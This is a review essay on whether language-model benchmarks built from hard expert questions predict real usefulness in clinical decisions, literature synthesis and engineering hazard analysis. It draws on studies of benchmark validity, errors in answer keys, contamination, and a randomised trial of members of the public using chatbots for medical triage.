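# From expert-question benchmarks to professional use: language models in clinical decisions, literature synthesis and engineering risk assessment

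## What are the three jobs, and how are language models tested for them?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to answer or continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks consist of hard questions written by specialists or taken from professional exams. A model that gets most of them right appears to know what a doctor or an engineer knows, but a high score doesn't establish whether it can help either of them in work where mistakes can injure people.

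A test score may well support different inferences about a language model's work in different jobs, because jobs differ in who acts on an answer and how long a mistake goes unnoticed. Medicine, scientific literature review and engineering safety differ a good deal in both respects.

### The three jobs

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about diagnosis, tests or treatment for a particular patient. For example, a 79-year-old woman might come into hospital short of breath, as many older patients do. She may have pneumonia, heart failure or a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and quite possibly more than one. Antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but not heart failure, which calls for drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. The clinician chooses the tests and often starts treatment before the results come back. The clinician acts on the software's advice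 within minutes or hours, and a mistake can harm or even kill the patient.

The outcome of a clinical decision is known soon. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 455,120 hospital stays of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers older people. The death rate was 3.5% at 7 days and 8.8% at 30 days. But a hospital often cannot tell from a single death whether the advice was to blame, because some patients die under perfect care and others recover despite a wrong first guess. It has to look at many patients to find out.

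Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining studies to answer a research question, as a systematic review does. Suppose a team has to determine whether a drug prevents deaths after a heart attack, when some trials favour the drug and others don't. The team fixes its question and its rules for which trials count, searches the databases, excludes most of the results based on their titles and abstracts, and reads the rest in full. It then weighs the trials by size and quality and combines their results. Much of the work is excluding papers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks rather than drug trials, but it gives an idea of the scale. A keyword search cut 46,114 conference articles to 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

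Most people who act on a review could not check it themselves. A committee turns it into a guideline, which clinicians follow without having read the trials. A wrong conclusion can then affect every patient the guideline covers until a new trial or another review contradicts it, which may take years. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because nothing in the finished text shows that the team wrongly discarded a trial. Bean and colleagues compared their model's screening with human decisions on a sample of 50 articles, but they acknowledge that the model may still have dropped relevant articles without anyone noticing.

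Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, along with the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. The engineering case is a real accident, described in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. A plant in Louisiana had two heat exchangers, or reboilers, that supplied heat to a distillation column. Both originally ran all the time, so the operators had to stop the column whenever the reboilers needed cleaning. In 2001 the owner, Williams, added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other stood by. Nobody foresaw that these valves could also cut off the standby reboiler from its pressure relief valve, which sat on top of the column.

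On 13 June 2013 a plant supervisor investigating a drop in hot-water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler, which held liquid propane and had no open path to the relief valve. About three minutes later the reboiler exploded. Two employees died, 167 people reported injuries, and the plant stayed shut for 18 months. A good hazard analysis would have included the warning that heating the reboiler with the valve closed would rupture it. Designers use such an analysis to decide whether to add a safeguard, and managers use it to decide whether to approve a change. The operators who work beside the equipment bear the consequences of those decisions.

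That missing line took twelve years to come to light. A long run without an accident is weak evidence that a list of hazards is complete. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) records a shorter delay at a caramel-colouring factory. The factory installed a reactor in 2021 with a relief system a quarter of the size it needed, and in 2024 the reactor exploded and killed two people. According to PCI Magazine's *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion*, the Florida chemical maker T2 Laboratories was on its 175th batch of a gasoline additive when its reactor exploded.

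### How a benchmark works

Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and then examine the claim its makers base on the score. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. The claim might be that a model "reasons well", which goes beyond school mathematics.

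Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 43.3% included tasks that their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused material from older benchmarks, and 31.2% included tasks that a language model had generated (many did more than one). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out more recent work and most work published in medical journals.

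Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. A program can ask the model to name an option. It can also take the probability the model assigns to each option, adjust for the option's length, and count the most probable one as the model's answer, as Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Scoring this way is inexpensive and repeatable, but the options themselves help the model. Guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, whereas a doctor seeing the breathless woman has no list of four diagnoses that is sure to include the correct one. When Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, varied the number of options in a set of medical exam questions, every model did worse as the number rose.

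With exact-answer scoring, the model produces the answer itself and a program compares it with a reference. This works for a number or the name of a drug, but not for a list of the ways a reboiler could fail or a treatment plan, which two good doctors might word completely differently.

Benchmark makers grade free-text answers with a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts. An answer about the breathless woman might gain points for ordering a chest X-ray and for asking about her heart, and lose points for sending her home. Experts often settle the criteria by the Delphi method, giving their opinions in rounds and revising them after seeing what the others thought. The score depends on who wrote the rubric, and a useful remark that they didn't anticipate may get no points.

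Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have another language model apply the rubric, a set-up called "LLM-as-a-judge". *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the same judge for the whole study; choosing one from a different family than the models under test, because models can be strongly biased toward output from their own family; having people re-mark a sample; and comparing the judge's disagreements with those people to their disagreements with each other.

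Whatever the test format, results are usually reported as an average, which can hide the errors that matter. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition recorded in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every patient who has the condition.

### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have worried for decades whether their tests measure what they are supposed to, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their vocabulary for the problem.

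*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Alaa and colleagues explain it with a depression questionnaire. Depression cannot be measured directly, as temperature can, so the questionnaire asks about symptoms. If it asked mostly about sleep and appetite and neglected low mood, someone with a stomach illness might score as depressed. Benchmark scores can also reflect something other than the intended ability. If a model's training text included the exam questions, a high score partly reflects memory; *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who received the question paper before the exam. One check, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows from older psychological literature, is whether different tests of the same ability agree with one another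 more than they agree with tests of something else.

*Ecological validity* is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble those of actual use. An exam question describes a patient in a tidy paragraph in which almost every detail matters. Alaa and colleagues found far more medical concepts in a large hospital's notes than in such paragraphs, and many of the concepts in the notes were irrelevant to the decision being made. Doing well on exam questions therefore does not show that a model can identify and ignore irrelevant details.

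*Predictive validity* is the degree to which test scores forecast results in actual use. The USMLE, the exam that doctors must pass to practise in the United States, does fairly well by this standard. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 1,744 physicians to the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher, enough to move an average doctor past roughly a third of colleagues, was associated with 6% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

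Both terms need a word of explanation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference. In this sample 2.7% of patients died. Applied to that average, an odds ratio of 0.94 means about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients in place of about 27. A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well: if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Here the upper end sits just short of 1, so the real difference could be very small. (The researchers also worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam's data and has an interest in the answer.)

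### Trials and proxies

Abulela and colleagues observed doctors at work without assigning them to groups. They adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and for several facts about the doctors and hospitals, but doctors with high scores may still differ from the rest in ways that no database records. A randomised trial addresses this problem by using chance to decide who gets the treatment. Apart from the treatment, the groups then differ only by chance, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance suggests that the treatment had an effect. The treatment can be access to a language model. For example, a hospital might give access to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and compare the two groups' patient outcomes.

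Deaths are rare, though, and a trial that waits for them has to be large. Researchers therefore often settle for a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the result people care about, such as an expert's rating of a doctor's note. Proxies are quicker, and sometimes they mislead. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* recounts a study of 101,251 heart-attack patients in which doctors with a specialist certificate were more likely to meet the standards of good care, such as giving aspirin, and yet their patients died no less often. (A different study in the same review did find fewer deaths among the patients of certified doctors.)

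Gray and colleagues compared the patient outcomes of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors with the doctors' ratings at the end of training and their scores on a certification exam. High ratings were not associated with better results on any patient outcome. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam had 8.0% lower 7-day mortality than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. This study was also observational, but it gives some reason not to dismiss exams as empty and rely on the judgement of experienced colleagues instead.

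### From the score to the job

Even if the USMLE predicts results for doctors, it may not do so for language models. Everyone who sits the exam for a licence also needs a medical degree, and has spent years among patients to get it. The exam therefore adds information about people who already have a great deal in common. A model that gives the same answers has none of that background. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam predicts results for models as it does for humans, so this has to be tested.

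In other fields, researchers have begun to check whether benchmark scores predict performance on related tasks. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 models from six families, using four popular common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks that call for similar reasoning, such as working out what a person wrongly believes. They built their predictions on five families, tested them on the sixth, and asked whether the benchmarks improved on predictions from model size and scores on unrelated tests. The benchmarks consistently helped for a few tasks. For others the gain depended on how it was measured, and some tasks remained nearly unpredictable. Revised versions of the benchmarks, with bad questions removed or reworded, predicted performance no better than the originals.

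That fits *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which holds that scores carry information but are not enough on their own. It is also an easier case than any of the three jobs, because the eight tasks were themselves short tests, one with only 31 items, and no clinician, reviewer or engineer had to use the answers.

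## Why are cross-domain expert questions thought to resemble professional reasoning?

Researchers rarely check benchmark scores against results at work, as Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) complain in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. (Their own evidence is 28 documented cases, which shows that good scores and poor results can go together but not how often they do.) So anyone who relies on the scores needs some other reason to think that they carry over to a job. The obvious one is resemblance: the questions look like the problems that professionals face, so a model that can answer them should be able to help with those problems. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

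1. Professional problems draw on several fields at once.
2. Solving them takes several steps.
3. Nobody can simply look up the answer.
4. Only another expert can tell a good answer from a bad one.
5. Hard questions written by experts share these features, so answering them takes the same ability.

The case that these questions resemble professional reasoning draws on claims from different papers. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls scientific discovery "inherently interactive, multi-constraint, and interdisciplinary". Its example is the design of a new material, which requires analytical chemistry, solid-state physics and a cost estimate, and in which later questions reuse the results of earlier ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that its questions "typically require graduate-level expertise", and it required each one to be "precise, unambiguous,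 solvable, and non-searchable". GPQA, a set of science questions from 2024, has "Google-proof" in its title.

The statements about searching and expertise describe exam questions, and extending them to jobs is a further claim. Phan and colleagues hope that their mathematics problems test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas", but they write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, agree that expert work is long and complicated, but they take this as a reason to distrust exam questions, which in their view mostly test recall or advanced retrieval. There is no consensus among these benchmark makers that a good exam result means a model is ready for a job.

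The premise that professionals combine fields supports only those cross-domain tests that require combining them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers more than a hundred subjects, but its contributors filed each question under a single one. A model could do well by knowing chemistry, law and classics without ever combining them. XDomainBench is cross-domain in a stronger sense, because a single session can require knowledge from up to four fields.

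### How the exams are built

GPQA is the smallest of these benchmarks. Gong and colleagues list it as having about 400 expert-level questions from three sciences, mostly asked one at a time. Liu and colleagues group it with exam-style tests that saturate quickly, meaning the leading models soon score too high for the test to distinguish them.

HLE was meant to outlast earlier benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions, competing for a $500,000 prize fund, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question was rejected if any model answered it correctly, but a multiple-choice question was allowed one correct answer, which could have been a guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that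 passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded these and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final set.

The questions are hard. One is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another, which the University of Sydney (2026) highlighted when *Nature* published the benchmark, requires translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest require a short exact answer, which a language model checks against the answer key.

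Scores at launch ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, because they had removed questions that models could answer. They thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The launch scores are for models from 2024 and January 2025, which newer models have long since replaced.

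Phan and colleagues also recorded each model's stated confidence in its answers. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. On HLE, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 73 to 89 percentage points. This gap is more directly relevant to professional use than accuracy is, because a clinician who receives ten equally confident answers cannot tell which ones to check.

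XDomainBench was built differently, with language models doing most of the writing. Gong and colleagues built 8,598 sessions, each a series of connected questions on one topic, from 20 scientific fields. They started from public question sets, but their paper isn't quite consistent about how they used them. According to one passage, the opening questions come directly from pools of single-field questions. According to others, a language model wrote each opening question to specification, and no public items went into the sessions unchanged. Three models estimated how hard each question was and how much it drew on each field. Models also supplied the answers, and the team deleted questions on which three models' answers differed widely. People then checked the sessions, with experts reviewing the critical cases.

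So the answer key largely records what three models agreed on. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that only experts can judge an answer. Experts may well be most needed on the questions where good models disagree.

Gong and colleagues report that accuracy falls from 38.7% to 27.1% as the number of fields in a session rises from one to four, and that the decline speeds up as fields are added. Those two figures are averages for six large models on questions with definite answers. The full series looks like this:

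| Fields in the session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions passed (%) | 38.7 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Recall (%) | 28.8 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 18.2 |

The headline figures are the share of sessions passed. A session passes if the proportion of correct answers exceeds a fixed threshold. The pass rate falls by 11.6 points overall, but 10.6 of those are lost between one field and two, and the rate hardly changes after that. Recall, the share of the reference answer's wording that appears in the model's answer, falls steadily as the number of fields grows, and slightly faster towards the end. Both measures suggest that mixing fields makes a session harder, but only recall suggests that each further field adds to the difficulty.

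A stranger result in the same data is that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, passed 74.6% of the single-field sessions, while GPT-5.2 passed 42.5%. Gong and colleagues credit Mixtral's design, in which different parts of the network handle different pieces of text. Another possibility is that the scoring rewards something besides scientific reasoning, such as matching the reference answer's phrasing. When the team rescored answers for meaning rather than wording, accuracy still fell from 37.1% with one field to 26.8% with four. This supports the overall trend, but these figures are averages across models and don't explain why Mixtral beat GPT-5.2 by 32 points.

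The best evidence here for testing fields in combination comes from the opening questions, where no earlier mistake could have affected the answer. Models did worse on an opening question that mixed fields than on the average of the corresponding single-field questions. Testing each field separately would not reveal this difficulty with combining fields, though the mixed questions may have been harder for some other reason.

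### Wrong answers and leaked questions

A test that resembles professional reasoning perfectly would still mislead if its answer key were wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. A contradicted answer is probably wrong, although the published research could be wrong instead.

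Ríos traces the errors to the way HLE selected its questions. The difficulty check kept questions that models failed, and a model that correctly answered a question with a wrong key would count as having failed. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and that models almost never gave the same wrong answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed the check, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is invented, and some attempts may have been repeats of the same question.

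The reviewers were not well placed to remove errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and did not have to check the answer in full. Phan and colleagues confirm that reviewers could leave a solution unverified if checking it would take more than five minutes.

Phan and colleagues have replied with their own audits. After the release they invited the public to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed or revised faulty questions. They now estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that one reviewer isn't enough,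 because in several cases someone on the panel knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm.

This is a reasonable defence of some of the disputed answers, but it also means that outsiders cannot verify them. Even by the organisers' figure, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in the subjects closest to medicine. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, and FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions it has vetted.

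*HLE-Verified* (2026) gives an idea of how much the errors affect scores. It had experts and models check each question and answer, confirming 668 items as correct in a first stage and repairing others in a second. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark than on the original. Some of that rise may be an artefact, since a check that relies partly on models could favour questions that models already answer well. Still, the rise is large given that only the test changed.

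Errors in the answer key also make very high scores hard to interpret. If 18% of the key's answers in a subject are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 82%, and a model that scores 95% has probably seen the key in its training text, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a subtler form that involves no leaked questions. Many teams keep whichever methods raise their scores on the same popular benchmark, so over time the methods become fitted to it.

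One way to detect leaked test questions is to compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this with GPT-4 and Codeforces, a website of programming puzzles. GPT-4 regularly solved easy puzzles published before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones published later. The same check works on any model whose training dates are known. Developers could also report how far their training text overlaps with the tests. Roig cites an October 2024 survey in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with that information. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of HLE questions because a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned the test.

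### Turning an exam question into a job

Even if the questions were correct and had been kept secret, it would still be unclear whether answering them resembles professional reasoning. One way to check is to rewrite an exam question as a task someone would have at work. For example, an exam question about the reboiler at the Williams plant might read: "A heat exchanger contains liquid propane. A closed valve separates it from its pressure relief valve. An operator lets in hot water. What is the main danger: corrosion, rupture, an impure product, or a frozen pipe?"

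Most people who know some school physics would choose rupture. The engineers who changed the plant in 2001 presumably knew that liquid propane expands when heated and that a closed vessel can burst, but nobody had asked them the question.

They had a proposal for new valves that would make cleaning easier. To turn that into the exam question, somebody had to go through the possible combinations of valve positions and work out what each would do. Even four valves that can each be open or shut allow 16 combinations, and most of them are harmless. The exam question gives the dangerous combination in its second sentence, but finding it is most of the work of a hazard analysis.

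The exam question also supplies the facts. An analyst at the plant would have had to ask what the standby reboiler might contain and whether the drawings matched the pipes, then find out by reading documents, walking around the site and talking to operators. Anyone who knows where to look can look up much of this information. HLE tried its questions on models with search tools and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. That makes sense for a test of what a model knows, but professionals are supposed to look things up. They can't look up the answer to a whole problem, but they can look up many parts of it.

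Engineers also have to decide what to do about a hazard. At this plant, they could have fitted a relief valve to each reboiler, locked the connecting valves open, or relied on a written procedure. These options differ in price and in how much they depend on an operator remembering something on a busy day. Competent engineers could defend more than one of them, but an exam key allows only one correct answer.

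Exams also count mistakes equally, even when their consequences at work would be very different. A model could lose one mark whether it lists a danger that turns out not to exist or leaves out the closed valve. An analyst who listed the nonexistent danger would waste some of the team's time, but leaving out the valve may contribute to two deaths.

The analyst also doesn't make the final decision. A manager approves the change or sends it back, perhaps after weighing it against ten other requests. A correct warning on page 40 protects nobody if the manager doesn't understand or believe it, and checking answers against a key can't detect that failure.

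Exam questions resemble some jobs more than others. A radiologist reading a single X-ray has the whole image and a fairly definite question to answer, so an exam on X-rays is relatively close to the work. An exam is much less like hazard analysis, where the job is to work out which questions to ask. The resemblance therefore has to be argued separately for each job, and a score averaged over a hundred subjects isn't evidence of it for any particular one.

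In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% offered some evidence that the test measures what its makers say it measures. That count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Most papers defined the ability they were testing (78.2%), but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" tend to be.

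The review also shows that a borrowed exam can keep features that made sense only for its original candidates. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Exams for doctors and engineers contain similar simplifications, such as a patient with only one disease.

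Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the finding that few benchmark makers compare their tests with realistic conditions would hold even if reviewers disagreed about many individual papers.

### Does failing at least rule a model out?

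Defenders of exams can accept these limits and still argue that exams set a minimum standard. Medical schools require students to pass written exams before they treat patients, but don't take a pass as proof that a student is ready. On this view, a model should have to score well on experts' questions before it advises experts, but a high score alone isn't enough.

A good score does seem necessary when an exam covers things that every practitioner has to know. If a model can't identify a blocked relief valve as dangerous, nobody should use it for hazard analysis. But an excellent emergency doctor would fail HLE badly, because it includes questions on subjects such as hummingbird tendons, which have no bearing on treating patients. HLE also excludes everything that the models of the time could answer, which presumably included most of what comes up on an ordinary day. A low score on HLE is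 therefore weak evidence about routine work, so the "necessary" half of the defence fails for HLE too.

The problem comes partly from how benchmarks replace one another. Phan and colleagues started HLE, with harder questions, because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular older test of academic knowledge, and its scores could no longer separate them. Making an academic exam harder often means asking about rarer material, which makes the test better at ranking models but less informative about common tasks.

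Roig offers some evidence that benchmark rankings don't carry over even to simple work. He tested 35 model configurations on office tasks, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying databases, with about 170,000 test items in all. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. He also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on professional exams: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created the office test and wants companies to adopt it. The tasks are also far simpler than a hazard analysis.

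Failure on obscure questions is still somewhat informative, however. The overconfidence that Phan and colleagues measured would be dangerous in any job if it also appeared on ordinary questions, but HLE contains too few of those to test whether it does.

### Tasks taken from professional work

To avoid exam questions, Liu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built XpertBench from tasks that researchers and practitioners with at least three years' experience wrote up from their own jobs. Each contributor described the situation, the background material and the output wanted, and supplied a reference answer. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks in seven areas, including law, finance, education, healthcare and engineering. In one finance task, the model has to compare two American defence companies for a credit rating committee, using figures it must find in their annual reports.

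The scoring is also closer to how a senior colleague might read a report. Each task has its own rubric, usually with 15 to 40 criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. A language model drafted the criteria, and experts then rewrote them and gave each one a weight from 1 to 10. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

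$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues ran the models on 245 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 64.8% and ByteDance's own Doubao 2.0 Pro with 64.5%. Scores varied a lot by field. GPT-5.4 reached 84.7% in finance, while the best score in engineering and applied sciences was 49.6%. Healthcare had too few tasks in the subset for a separate score, so the benchmark provides little evidence yet about clinical work.

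The order of the top three models probably means little, because less than two points separate first from third. If a model's scores on single tasks typically lie 25 points above or below its average, its average over 245 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, and only 16.0% of the benchmark makers in Bean and colleagues' review reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models.

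The judge is another source of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers after seeing how experts had marked another model's answer to the same task. It agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the test and came last, with 38.2%. This doesn't disqualify it as a judge, because checking an answer against criteria is easier than writing one, but a judge weaker than the models it marks will sometimes accept their mistakes.

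This kind of test captures only part of the reboiler problem. It includes some of the searching, because models have to find documents themselves. Liu and colleagues observed that persistent browsing could hurt by burying the main line of analysis under irrelevant material. The scoring weights reflect that some omissions matter more than others. But the model is still given the problem and a description of the desired output. Liu and colleagues also kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria, to avoid marking by personal preference. This is sensible for scoring, but it removes many of the cases in which good professionals would disagree. The test also leaves out the manager or patient who would receive the answer and decide what to do with it.

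The XpertBench paper compares its benchmark with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that also takes its tasks from real occupations, and claims to have more tasks and better coverage of education and the humanities. More tasks from more occupations would help with the worry about obscure questions, but they wouldn't test whether a model can identify the problem itself, as long as each task states it.

Liu and colleagues wanted tasks that were typical and frequent but also difficult for current models, so they would have left out common tasks that models already do well. The scores may therefore understate how well models do on an average day's work, much as HLE's do, though probably by less.

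A score of 66% is also easy to misread as completing two-thirds of the tasks, because Liu and colleagues call it a "success rate". By their formula, it means that answers met about two-thirds of the weighted criteria on average, which doesn't show how many answers were good enough to use. For example, a hazard analysis might be graded on 17 criteria, the average number in XpertBench, with the maximum weight of 10 for the warning about the closed valve and a weight of 5 for each of the other 16. An analysis that missed only that warning would score 80 out of 90, or 89%.

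## Do medical test scores predict how well people decide with a model's help?

Benchmarks leave out the person who describes the problem to the model, reads the reply and decides what to do. Researchers can study what that person does without endangering anyone by giving people written cases, letting some of them use a model, and scoring their decisions. Patients and clinicians need to be considered separately, because a patient may not know which symptoms matter and has little to check the reply against.

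### Patients with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

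Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind their choice. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. The team collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

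Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Using a model made people worse at this task. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which would put its rate at roughly 47%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so at most 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the users, so using a model didn't help people choose what to do.

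Part of the loss happened before users made any decision. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in 65.7% when conversing with participants. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ from 90.8% to 73.2%. Command R+ therefore ranked last on the full scenarios and first in conversation, although the conversation ranking could be due to chance because the margins of error were about six points either way.

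In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

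The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

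The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 95% to 34%. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for wrong ones. A model that named five possibilities therefore had a better chance of a match than the participants, who wrote short lists. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better than the participants who used models, so the scoring doesn't explain why the models failed to help.

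The participants weren't ill, and they were paid £2.25 each. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it worse. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may well ask better follow-up questions, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether improvements on medical tests will benefit real users.

### Could anyone have predicted this from test scores?

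The team compared their results with those from two cheaper kinds of test. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, then compared each model's score on the gallstone questions, for example, with how well its users did on the gallstone scenario. The two scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

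The second was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient. It was given a scenario and told to act like someone with no medical knowledge. It then chatted with one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people facing the same scenario disagreed.

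Simulated results that are too high on average could still be useful if they were higher in the scenarios where people did better. To check, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated results to the human ones, scenario by scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that ten extra points in the simulation went with ten extra points among people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so higher simulated scores did not go with higher human scores.

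These checks may somewhat understate how well the exam predicts users' results. Only 6 of the MedQA questions were about tinnitus and 10 about subarachnoid haemorrhage, and a score from so few questions is mostly noise, which would hide a modest correlation. The comparison is also mainly between scenarios, whereas someone choosing a chatbot wants to know whether a model with a better exam score will give its users better results, and three models are too few to answer that. The study does show that users can do very poorly with a model that has a high exam score, even on questions about the relevant diseases.

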